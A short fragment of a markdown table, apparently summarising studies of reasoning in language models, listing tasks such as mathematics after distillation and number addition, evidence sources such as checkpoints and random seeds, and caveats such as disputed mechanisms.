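| Mechanism disputed | Mathematics after distillation | Base and reasoning models | Low recovery may reflect the method |
| No internal evidence | Adding longer numbers, answering exam questions, forming questions | Random seeds and sizes | Finished networks only |
| | Apparent moments of insight | Written solutions at each checkpoint | Very little improvement to explain |
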